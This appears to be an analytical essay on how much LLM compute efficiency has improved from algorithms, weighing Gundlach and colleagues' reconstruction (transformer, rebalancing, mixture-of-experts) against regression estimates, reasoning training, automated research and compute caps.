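GPT-3 used nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, and its training succeeded at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Later changes therefore weren't necessary for runs of that size, though they may have made them smoother. They could still be necessary for the much larger runs developers have attempted since.

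Some engineering work has a similar hidden benefit. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that keeping chips busy takes a lot of work as they become faster and developers spread training across more of them. If that work succeeds, utilization stays about the same from year to year when it would otherwise have fallen.

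## Adding the parts up

Gundlach and colleagues multiply their separate estimates to get a total gain of about 3,360x at their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The transformer accounts for 72% of that gain on a log scale, and its share stays above half under every alternative assumption tried below. The total is much less certain, and it is well below the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues estimated from published results.

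### The reconstruction

The total gain is the product of three factors. Replacing the LSTM with a transformer sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives 352x, and rebalancing model size against data gives 3.7x. Everything else gives 2.6x, which combines 2x for mixture-of-experts (MoE), a figure taken from the literature, with about 1.3x for smaller changes to the transformer.

| Source of the gain | Gain | Log share of 3,360x | Log share of 22,000x |
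|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 352x | 72% | 59% |
| Rebalancing | 3.7x | 16% | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2x | 9% | 7% |
| Smaller changes | 1.3x | 3% | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 6.5x | | 19% |

In this reconstruction, only the transformer and rebalancing have gains that grow with compute, and together they account for 88% of the 3,360x (calculated and rounded). On a log scale, the unexplained part of the 22,000x is larger than the contribution of rebalancing.

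### Why the total halved

The first version of the paper, from November 2025, gave a total of 6,930x. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues published for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still uses that figure.

The whole difference comes from the transformer, whose estimated gain fell from 725x to 352x. The same revision raised the estimated gain at small scale, from 6.3x to 7.9x at a loss of 5.3 and from 26x to 29x at a loss of 4.4, but the estimated gain now grows more slowly with compute. Between the 2017 and 2023 budgets, it rose eightfold in the first version, from 91x to 725x, and rises 4.6-fold in the revised one, from 77x to 352x.

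The largest LSTM in the first version had 11.2 million parameters, compared with 20.5 million in the current one. The larger models probably helped bring the fitted slopes closer together, though changes in tuning may also have contributed. A modest revision to some very small experiments halved the estimate for 2023.

The shares barely changed, because halving a number in the thousands reduces its logarithm by less than 10%. In the first version, the transformer and rebalancing accounted for 89% of the gain.

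Some well-known commentary relies on the older figures. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho mentions a gain of more than 20,000x at 10²³ FLOP. That number comes from extending the first version's curves to 2025 budgets, so it doesn't confirm his own 22,000x, although the two are close. The first version's figure for 2023 was 6,930x.

### Why the parts do not multiply

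Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an early-style one that differs in four components: the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. They measured the gain from each by putting the older choices back one at a time. If these gains multiplied, the early-style transformer would need 3.55 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needs only 1.33 times as much.

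The separate gains also multiply to more than the measured gain over the longer path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, at 21.7x compared with 7.9x. Dividing out the four components leaves about 6x for the architecture in both cases (calculated), so nearly all of the overlap is among the smaller changes.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to how well components suit one another, and use the Ford Model T as an analogy. A Model T runs well on Model T parts, but one of those parts could ruin a modern car. Similarly, an old component can make a modern transformer much worse even if it was only a small handicap in the transformer it was designed for.

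Gains multiply exactly if researchers measure them in sequence, comparing each version of the model with the one just before it, but the credit each change gets then depends on the order. Suppose developers start with the early-style transformer and move the normalization last. Just before that step, the model is a modern transformer with normalization in the old place. It needs 1.87 times as much compute as the finished model, so moving the normalization gets credit for 1.87x. But the starting model needed only 1.33 times as much compute as the finished one, so all the earlier changes together had a "gain" of 0.71x, which means they made training less efficient.

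If developers instead add the position encoding last, it gets credit for 1.44x and the other changes get credit for 0.92x (both calculated). The models and measurements are the same in both orderings. Normalization would account for more than twice the total log gain in the first ordering, and the position encoding would account for more than all of it in the second.

A Shapley value would average each change's contribution over every order of adding the changes, but it requires results for all 16 combinations of old and new components. Gundlach and colleagues use a simpler rule, shrinking the separate gains by the same proportion on a log scale until their product matches the combined gain. This reduces the normalization gain from 1.87x to about 1.15x and the position encoding gain from 1.44x to about 1.09x (calculated). The adjusted gains don't measure how much each change contributed in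 the order developers adopted them.

### How the shares depend on the assumptions

The table changes one assumption at a time, using estimates from earlier sections (all calculated):

| Assumption changed | Total gain | Transformer | Rebalancing | MoE | Smaller changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,360x | 72% | 16% | 9% | 3% |
| MoE saves 7x, as in Tian and colleagues' sparse design | about 12,000x | 62% | 14% | 21% | 3% |
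| Rebalancing saves 1.6x, as estimated for GPT-3 | 3,360x | 83% | 6% | 9% | 3% |
| The LSTM's exponent is as close to the transformer's as in the speech experiment | about 310x | 61% | 23% | 12% | 4% |

With the sparse MoE design, which developers mostly adopted after 2023, MoE overtakes rebalancing as the second-largest source.

The total stays the same in the third row because when the gain from rebalancing is smaller, more of the unadjusted 1,309x is attributed to the transformer. The sum of the two shares is therefore more reliable than either share alone.

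The total in the last row is smaller by more than a factor of ten, yet the transformer's log share is still 61%. Log shares change little when a large factor is wrong, so they are more robust than the total. For the same reason, a plausible share is no evidence that the total is plausible, since the total is very sensitive to the exponents.

The compute budget affects the total more than any of these assumptions. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same reconstruction totals only about 20x, of which MoE and the smaller changes account for nearly a third on a log scale (calculated). The small-scale total stays below 100x even with Gundlach and colleagues' uncertain estimates for training text and tokenizers added. The first version of the paper compares the 20x with Moore's law, the historical doubling of components on a chip about every two years, which would give 32x over a decade. By that comparison, someone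 training a tiny model may have gained less from new algorithms than from new chips.

### What could fill the gap

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better training text gave a gain of up to 3x and better tokenizers a gain of 1.68x. They left both out of the total because they consider the estimates highly uncertain. Together, the two gains would explain up to 5x of the missing 6.5x.

The 1.68x estimate for the tokenizer looks too high. A better tokenizer saves compute by splitting the same text into fewer tokens. Steve Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the estimate comes from applying a tokenizer built for English to text in many languages, a mistake that few developers would make. It cites a comparison of GPT-2's tokenizer with a recent one, which found that compression differed by 0 to 15%, depending on the type of text.

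For this gap, the right figure for improvements in training text could be well below the 12.0x that Patel and Han measured. Using 12.0x would more than fill the gap and take the total to about 40,000x. But Patel and Han scored models on benchmark questions, while Ho and colleagues' regression uses loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text. Developers filter training text partly to improve benchmark scores, and Byrnes argues that this filtering helps only slightly with predicting a fixed collection of text.

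Longer passages may also have contributed. All of Gundlach and colleagues' models processed 128 tokens at a time, so their experiments couldn't measure the benefit of longer passages. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that longer passages could account for 10 to 60% of the yearly improvement that they attribute to algorithms. The unexplained 19% is within that range, so longer passages alone might explain it.

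Making long passages practical took new methods. In the original transformer, every attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel) has its own keys and values, and storing them takes a lot of memory when the text is long. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, has all the heads share one set. This saved memory but lowered quality somewhat, and later methods recovered most of the loss. Byrnes considers this work very important but found no good estimate of its value. Much of it also came too late to be counted here. Hans Gundlach replied to the post that his paper covers only innovations up to the first half of 2023, which excludes multi-head latent attention, one of the main later methods.

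Some gains may never have been published. A commenter on Byrnes's post found that Gopher, DeepMind's model from 2021, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on the HellaSwag benchmark, even though its size and training data were poorly balanced. Nothing in DeepMind's paper obviously explains this. Byrnes suggests that Gopher may have had better training text, since its collection included about 20 times as much text from books. Private tuning is another possibility. The comparison is informal, and the commenter wrote most of it with an AI model, but it illustrates how a large advantage could exist without any named invention.

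The gap could also be smaller than 6.5x, or not exist. Ho and colleagues' rounded halving time of 8 months implies a saving of about 11,600x instead of 22,000x, and the reconstruction with a 7x gain from MoE gives about 12,000x, which would account for all of that saving.

### Whether the agreement is evidence

The reconstruction accounts for 81% of the 22,000x on a log scale (calculated). Gundlach and colleagues conclude that they can account for most of the efficiency gains over the period. Several things make the agreement between these two very different methods less informative than it would be if they had found the same number independently.

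Both estimates are extremely uncertain. The regression's pooled interval for the halving time corresponds to savings from 28x to impossibly large, so almost any reconstruction would be consistent with it. If Whitfill's first-pass correction is right, the regression's total falls to about 3x, and the reconstruction is about a thousand times too high.

The regression and the reconstruction also measure different things. The regression compares models that had different training text, tokenizers and context lengths, so its estimate includes improvements in all three. The reconstruction leaves these out, so it should give a lower total. Byrnes raises this as an objection to the first version of the reconstruction, which came within about 3x of the regression. He argues that if longer context and the other omitted changes mattered, something in the reconstruction must be slightly too large. The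 gap is now 6.5x, which allows for a larger contribution from the omitted changes.

Gundlach and colleagues compare their own total for the eleven years from 2012 with Ho and colleagues' 22,000x, which represents nine years of progress from 2014. At the same halving time of 7.5 months, eleven years would give about 200,000x (calculated). Their total would still be 3,360x, because it starts from an LSTM in either case, so the gap would be about 60x (calculated).

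Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the regression makes the growing value of a few old inventions look like a steady supply of new ones, and Byrnes agrees. A commenter on his post doubts this, because the regression includes many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute in different years. If a later transformer did no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the fit should show no progress between them. The objection is sound in principle, but compute rose so closely with time in the data that the fit can't separate their effects well, as the commenter acknowledges.

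Ho takes the argument seriously, although it would undermine the usual interpretation of his own result. He says the experiments lend "quite a bit of weight" to the idea that gains depend on scale. But he doesn't want to rely too heavily on one paper that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude, and he is unsure whether either scale or better data fully explains the pace. He thinks better data more easily explains why AI capabilities improved during the year before his February 2026 review without much growth in training compute.

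The close match between the totals therefore adds little support to either. The experiments are better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, and that evidence does not depend on the regression.

### How fast the rest has improved

People who work with these models disagree widely about progress since the transformer. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving by about 4x a year. Byrnes estimates a total gain of roughly 10x from 2018 to early 2026, or about 1.3x a year, excluding the transformer itself and rebalancing.

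In a passage quoted in Byrnes's post, Amodei describes a stream of "compute multipliers", innovations that give the same result for less money. He says every leading company regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally a very large one of about 10x. He cites his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68x a year, which excluded hardware and the efficiency of running models on it, and says the pace has probably increased a lot since then.

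Byrnes takes this to imply a gain of at least 3,000x over seven years. Three of the very large multipliers alone would give 1,000x. Some readers objected that Amodei was describing only the current rate. Byrnes doesn't accept that this changes much, but Amodei's wording supports the objection. If the rate had risen smoothly from 1.68x to 4x a year, the total over seven years would be about 800x (calculated), well below 3,000x but still far above 10x.

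#### What counts as a multiplier

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Amodei includes ways of running the same calculation more efficiently on the hardware, which don't reduce the number of operations.

Byrnes suspects this leads to double counting. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' maximum speed, then buys more chips. The larger cluster spends more time moving data, so utilization falls to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. The engineers might reasonably claim a 1.5x improvement. But with utilization back at 60%, the company's compute has grown in proportion to the number of chips, and multiplying that growth by 1.5 would count the same gain twice.

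The available figures fit this account. A commenter collected reported utilization for five large training efforts between 2019 and 2025. Utilization ranged from 30% to 55% and did not rise steadily.

Amodei may also include better training data. Byrnes thinks the wording suggests otherwise, while some of his readers had assumed that data was included.

#### Whether 10x is too low

Byrnes's 10x is an informal estimate. He allows 3x for MoE, less than 1.5x for the changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, and 2x for everything else, which multiply to about 9x. He says he isn't an expert and has never trained a language model.

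Byrnes first estimated only 3x to 5x. A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, and listed many from three recent Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. These included much sparser MoE layers, training the model to predict several tokens at once, the Muon optimizer, and rewriting training text with a language model. Byrnes raised his estimate in response.

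A long list doesn't necessarily mean a large gain, because many items could save little or overlap. The commenter valued Muon at about 2x, for example, whereas careful comparisons on models of up to about a billion parameters found 1.1x to 1.4x. The objection is stronger for MoE, since replacing Byrnes's 3x with the 7x estimated for a recent sparse design would raise his total to about 21x, or nearly 1.5x a year (calculated).

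Measurements on small models give similar rates. Patel and Han's recipes improved by 1.24x a year, and the analyses that METR cites found 1.6x to 1.7x for models of GPT-2's size. Gains that grow with compute would be larger at a leading company's budgets, and Patel and Han give this as one reason their rates are lower than Ho and colleagues' 3x. Their experiment also left out better tokenizers and newly collected or AI-generated text.

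The public evidence therefore favours a rate much closer to Byrnes's for architecture, optimizers and training settings. It can't rule out Amodei's 4x for a broader category that includes data and engineering. Amodei can also see his own company's unpublished methods, which none of these measurements cover.

### Dividing up nanochat's cost

Byrnes checks his estimate against nanochat, the project in which Andrej Karpathy matched GPT-2 at about a 600th of the original cost. He suggests that the 600-fold fall could break down like this:

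| Source | Factor | Log share (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6x | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x | 25% |
| More efficient use of the hardware | 2.5x | 14% |
| Better training text | 8x | 33% |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend, a 30% yearly improvement in operations per dollar. Byrnes chose the others as plausible values that multiply to 600. The split therefore shows that a modest gain from algorithms is compatible with a large fall in cost, but many other splits would fit just as well.

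As a rough check, Patel and Han measured separate gains of 3.7x for recipes and 12.0x for text, reasonably close to Byrnes's 5x and 8x. But Byrnes multiplies his two factors to get 40x, while Patel and Han measured only about 15x when they updated both. If nanochat's combined gain from recipes and text were also about 15x, more efficient use of the hardware would have to contribute about 6.7x instead of 2.5x to reach the same total (calculated).

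## Whether gains of this size can come again

The transformer and the rebalancing of model size against data account for most of the reconstructed saving in compute, and a developer can make each of those changes only once. Later changes have saved much less. Matching GPT-3 in 2026 would probably take 8 to 80 times less compute than OpenAI used in 2020, not counting gains from better training text. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, about 3x a year, it would take about 700 times less.

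A gain as large as the transformer's could still come from methods that improve efficiency only in very large training runs, from training models to reason, or from AI systems that do research. Of these, only reasoning training has so far had a measured gain close to that size, and only on some benchmarks.

### What is left after the change

The gain from correcting a misallocation is limited, because a developer who already uses the right balance has nothing more to recover. Developers could be making other mistakes of this kind. They now also have to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how good the current split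 is.

An architecture is also replaced only once, but the measured gain can keep growing as compute budgets grow. The transformer's gain over the LSTM rose in this way from 77x in 2017 to 352x in 2023. For a laboratory that already used transformers in 2017, the switch did not reduce its compute needs any further, but each increase in compute lowered the loss more than it would have with LSTMs.

The supply of small improvements has no obvious limit. In the analyses that METR cites, the FLOP efficiency of GPT-2-sized models improved by 1.6x to 1.7x a year, largely through many minor changes. Over ten years, 1.6x a year would give a gain of about 110x, while the 1.24x a year measured for published recipes would give only about 9x (both calculated). Small changes could eventually match a large invention, but only if developers kept finding them at something like the speedrun's pace.

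### Progress relative to what

When the gain from an old invention grows with compute, it can look like a series of new inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design and differ only in compute, which grows exponentially. The series becomes about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but its gain over dense transformers stays at 2x, which is a 0% rate of progress.

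The table starts from an invented gain of 100x over the LSTM, and assumes that compute grows 4.1-fold a year (calculated):

| Year | Training compute | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over a dense transformer | Gain over the previous year's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 100x | 2x | |
| 3 | 69x | 430x | 2x | 1x |
| 6 | 4,750x | 1,900x | 2x | 1x |

In this example, nobody discovers anything after year 0. The 63% is approximate, because the fitted exponents for the modern transformer and the LSTM give 48% a year if each comparison holds the LSTM's compute fixed and 73% if it holds the transformer's fixed (calculated). The 0% assumes that mixture-of-experts always saves 2x. Under Tian and colleagues' formula, its gain over a dense transformer would grow by about 15% a year with no change in design.

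Measuring gains against a mistake that developers have abandoned can also mislead. Near 2023 budgets, the gain over a transformer sized by Kaplan and colleagues' rule grows by roughly 60% a year with the original Chinchilla constants, or 44% with the refitted ones (calculated). Developers who have stopped following that rule get none of this growth.

The choice of reference matters for forecasts. A transformer's scaling law already includes everything the transformer gains from larger budgets. A forecaster who uses that law to predict the loss of future models, and also multiplies the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute by 1.63 for "algorithmic progress", counts the same benefit twice. After five years, this would overstate effective compute by a factor of about 12 (calculated). The 63% yearly gain would be correct only with the LSTM's scaling law.

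A steady trend is therefore weak evidence of new discoveries. Better evidence would come from comparing each year's best method with the previous year's at the same budget, then repeating the comparison at other budgets.

### Reaching GPT-3's level again

GPT-3 is a useful reference because it already has the transformer's gain built in. OpenAI trained it in 2020 with about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer who wanted to reach the same loss now could save compute only through changes that GPT-3 lacked:

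| Change since GPT-3 | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3x | 3x |
| Mixture-of-experts | 2x | 7x |
| Other changes to architecture and recipe | 1.3x | 3.7x |
| Product (calculated) | about 8x | about 78x |

The new run would need between 4 × 10²¹ and 4 × 10²² FLOP, a saving of 1.4x to 2.1x a year over six years. Excluding rebalancing, which can't happen again, the saving is 1.2x to 1.7x a year. All of these figures are calculated.

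These factors come from different scales. The rebalancing estimate applies to GPT-3's budget, the 7x for mixture-of-experts applies to 10²² FLOP, and the recipe estimates apply to runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP or less. Multiplying them assumes they don't overlap, which was a poor assumption for the small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested together.

Some of the individual estimates may also be too high. The refitted Chinchilla constants reduce GPT-3's rebalancing gain to 1.6x, which would lower the range to about 4x to 41x (calculated). The 1.3x for smaller changes is measured from a 2017-style transformer, but GPT-3 already applied normalization before each layer, so it already had part of that gain. The Muon optimizer, however, might add 1.1x to 1.4x.

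A comparison of finished models suggests a larger saving. In Epoch AI's 2026 review, Anson Ho points to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model released by OpenAI in 2025, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on the MMLU exam questions. The way MMLU scores rose with compute in earlier GPT models implies that this improvement reflects progress of 2x to 5x a year, or roughly 30x to 3,000x over five years (calculated).

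The low end of that range is within the 8x to 80x, and the high end is far above it. Better training text and training after pretraining probably explain much of the difference, since both can raise test scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text nearly as much. How much less it now takes to match GPT-3 therefore depends on whether the developer wants to match its loss or its test scores.

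### Why the largest gains may be over

Gundlach and colleagues describe long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future progress may also depend on finding new architectures. But the eleven years they study contain only one such change. If inventions of this kind arrive at random, the 95% interval for the average wait between them, calculated here, runs from two years to four centuries. So although large gains have been concentrated in a few changes, the historical record can't be used to predict how soon the next one will come.

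The candidates tested since then offer much smaller gains. xLSTM's lead over the transformer shows no sign of growing with compute. The layer-adding transformer that Chen and colleagues tested has a growing advantage, but they project a gain of only 2.7x at 10²⁵ FLOP.

It would take a great many small changes to make up for this. Matching the transformer's 352x would take 62 improvements of 10% each, even if none of them overlapped (calculated). The speedrun's contributors have set that many records, but most of the recent ones saved only about 1%.

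Shared discoveries also appear to have played a limited role in the progress of commercial models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* estimates that algorithmic improvements available to all developers raised compute efficiency by 7.5x in total, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. On a log scale, shared algorithms account for about 19% of the combined increase (calculated). According to the paper, frontier progress may slow significantly if it has to rely more on algorithms.

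The same paper finds that the compute needed for a given capability differs by up to 61x between developers' technologies, and that models from the same developer also vary a lot. The least efficient developers could still gain a great deal by copying better methods, although the leaders could not. The analysis excludes models with reasoning training, which is one of the most important recent changes.

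#### Training text

Improvements in training text face a different limit, the supply of text. Many public collections are drawn from the same web crawl, and stricter filtering leaves less text for large runs. Forethought cites a paper, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

Developers also add to the stock of training data by paying experts to write new material and using AI models to generate more. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that companies wouldn't spend billions of dollars a year on expert data if it didn't improve their best models. He has no estimate of how much compute the expert data saves.

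#### Catching up

The compute needed to match earlier models has fallen quickly, which seems to contradict the case for a slowdown, but distillation from larger models could explain much of the drop. MIRI's highest estimate is a drop of about 60x a year, or a halving every two months.

A commenter on Byrnes's post argues that distillation is itself a one-time gain. Small models improve suddenly when developers first adopt it. After that, they improve only as fast as the large models they learn from, unless the distillation method improves too. Byrnes replies that better large models still make better teachers, so the compute needed to run a model of a given quality can keep falling. Both can be right, because small models can keep improving with their teachers without any new gain from distillation.

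### Methods that look modest when found

Methods whose savings grow with scale are easy to underestimate in small experiments. At a loss of 5.3, the transformer reduced compute by only 7.9x compared with an LSTM, and at 10¹⁹ FLOP, rebalancing model size and training data saved almost nothing. Byrnes suggests this is one reason the error in Kaplan and colleagues' rule lasted two years. The error wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and finding it required many expensive runs.

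A useful method could even do harm in a small experiment. Suppose a new architecture has a scaling exponent of 0.103, compared with 0.093 for the modern transformer, and the two reach the same loss at 10¹⁹ FLOP. With the same irreducible loss, the gain at other budgets would be (calculated, with the new architecture's compute fixed):

| Training compute | Gain from the new architecture |
|---|---|
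| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 0.6x |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1x |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.6x |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.4x |

A researcher limited to 10¹⁷ FLOP would probably abandon a method that wastes compute at that scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that limits on compute make large improvements harder to discover as well as to use.

In Forethought's account, such methods have become discoverable in groups as budgets have grown. Researchers can't recognize the methods in a group until they can afford training runs large enough to show the benefit. After that, the methods become easier to find, because their advantage over a well-tuned older method keeps growing. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice.

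The argument explains how large gains could recur, but it doesn't show that the next pool contains anything as valuable as the transformer. The best recent example, mixture-of-experts with many small experts, has an estimated gain of about 7x at 10²² FLOP, far below several hundredfold.

Researchers also discover failures as budgets grow. Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said many innovations look good only at small scale. Ho thinks it would probably be hard to find many changes that greatly improve models without more compute, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. That is a reasonable guess about methods that work in small runs, but a weaker one about methods that nobody could have tested until recently.

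### Reasoning training

Training models to reason is the clearest large gain since 2023, but the reconstruction does not include it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to work through a problem in many steps before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025).

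One analysis fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the pretraining compute at which the curve matched a reasoning model's score, and compared this with the compute used to pretrain that model's probable base model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 scored as well as GPT-4o would have with about 9 times its pretraining compute. Estimates for other models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The extra training probably used less than 20% as much compute as the original pretraining.

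Ho and Berg consider the gain on these benchmarks plausibly larger than the transformer's, but estimates of the transformer's gain vary widely. Their comparison seems reasonable if the transformer's gain was 7x, as Ho and colleagues estimate, but 10x is far below the reconstruction's estimate of 352x.

In a comparison of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, only about half of the reasoning gain came from training, and the other half came from the longer reasoning the model does when someone uses it. On a log scale, each half of a 10x gain is about 3.2x (calculated). Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking, so a developer who reduces pretraining compute this way uses more compute on every answer.

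The evidence has other weaknesses. Ho and Berg had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, ignored other improvements made between the two, and had data for only a few models. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined. The gains were largest in subjects such as mathematics, where software can check answers and training can reward correct ones.

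Reasoning training still weakens the claim that large gains are over. It arrived within about two years of the end of the period Gundlach and colleagues studied, and a regression on loss would not have captured its effect. The gain from reasoning training can't simply be multiplied by the 8x to 80x for GPT-3, because it describes test scores and those factors mostly describe loss on text.

Whether the gain will keep growing is less clear. In 2025, Ho and Berg expected high returns for at least another year. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably depends strongly on scale, because a model must sometimes succeed at a task before training can reinforce the success, and small models often don't. But Forethought found no study that measures the gain as a function of compute. As of early 2026, Epoch AI had too little public data on compute used after pretraining to estimate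 a reliable trend.

### Automated research

AI systems could also speed up the search for improvements. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become self-sustaining, meaning AI progress would accelerate without more human researchers or more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In their calibration, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points. To keep up the pace of progress, research effort must grow as fast as efficiency, so a 4.5-point gain would have to double research effort. That requires each point to raise research productivity by roughly 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about 1.5-fold (calculated).

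By this estimate, the feedback speeds up research but can't sustain an acceleration on its own. The feedback seems to be getting stronger. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic reported that its own staff were roughly 4 times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The productivity figures are self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider their size hard to interpret.

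The 15% threshold also depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress, 3x a year, which comes from Ho and colleagues' regression. With Ho's newer guess of 10x a year, and everything else unchanged, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. If only 1.5x a year came from research and the rest from growing compute, the threshold would rise to about 42% (both thresholds calculated). Whether the estimate exceeds the threshold therefore depends largely on where the past gains came from.

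Automation may also help least with the kinds of changes that produced the largest gains. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI systems to make faster progress on work that takes little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than on new architectures, which take compute-heavy training runs to test. Suppose two parts of a process each use half of the compute. If AI systems make one part 100 times as efficient and can't improve the other, the total gain is only about 2x (calculated). Progress would speed up briefly, then slow down until someone improved the other part.

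### Limits on compute

Governments could cap the size of training runs, or shortages of chips and electricity could stop budgets from growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect that such limits might substantially slow algorithmic progress, because most past gains depended on scale.

Part of that slowdown would exist only in the measurements. If budgets stopped growing, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would stop growing too, but laboratories that already use transformers would lose only the benefit of larger runs. Practical algorithmic progress would slow only if researchers found fewer new methods, or if new methods gained less because the runs were smaller.

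Forethought uses figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much growing compute budgets affected measured progress. The estimated gain from 2017 to 2025 is 21,400x with growing budgets, but only 155x if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The compute needed for the same performance would then have halved about every 13 months instead of every 7.

The current curves give a gain of about 160x at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with the current total of 3,360x at the 2023 budget. Over the eleven years from 2012, these gains correspond to halving times of about 18 months and 11 months (calculated, with the transformer's compute fixed). The revision and the longer period change the rates considerably, but progress at the fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP is still clearly slower. Most of the gain at that budget also comes from the transformer, and the later changes in the reconstruction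 add only about 2.6x over six years.

These rates matter for a proposed international agreement that would cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3x a year, so that a cap weakens quickly unless governments also restrict research. The table shows how much compute a capped run would be worth after five years, measured by the methods available at the start (calculated):

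| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis for the rate | Equivalent compute after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | Rate assumed in the proposal | 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1.6x | Reconstruction at 10¹⁸ FLOP, transformer included | 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1.2x | Reconstruction at 10¹⁸ FLOP, later changes only | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

If the lower rates are more accurate, a cap would last much longer and there would be less reason to restrict research. But the lower rates leave out better data and everything after pretraining. A single change like reasoning training could provide as much as five years of progress at 1.6x a year.

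Forethought argues that scale dependence also makes it harder to follow the opposite policy of slowing research on algorithms while letting training runs grow. The proposal *AI 2040* takes this approach and would let runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² FLOP by 2035. Larger runs would make good methods more obvious, so their discovery would be harder to prevent.

Past progress at a fixed compute budget was slower than the headline rates, which suggests that future progress would also be slower if compute stayed fixed. But if each range of budgets has its own set of useful methods, the methods available at 10²⁷ FLOP could be much more or much less valuable than those at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought therefore treats scale dependence as a reason to put less trust in any extrapolation from the past.

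Researchers would also adapt to a limit on compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that methods that help most in large runs may be common because compute was growing while researchers worked. Under a limit, they might look harder for methods that save compute in small runs. A cap on the size of each run would still allow many small experiments, and developers could keep improving training data and the tasks used for reinforcement learning. Ho considers better data a possible way around the compute bottleneck, though he notes that its value might also depend on scale.
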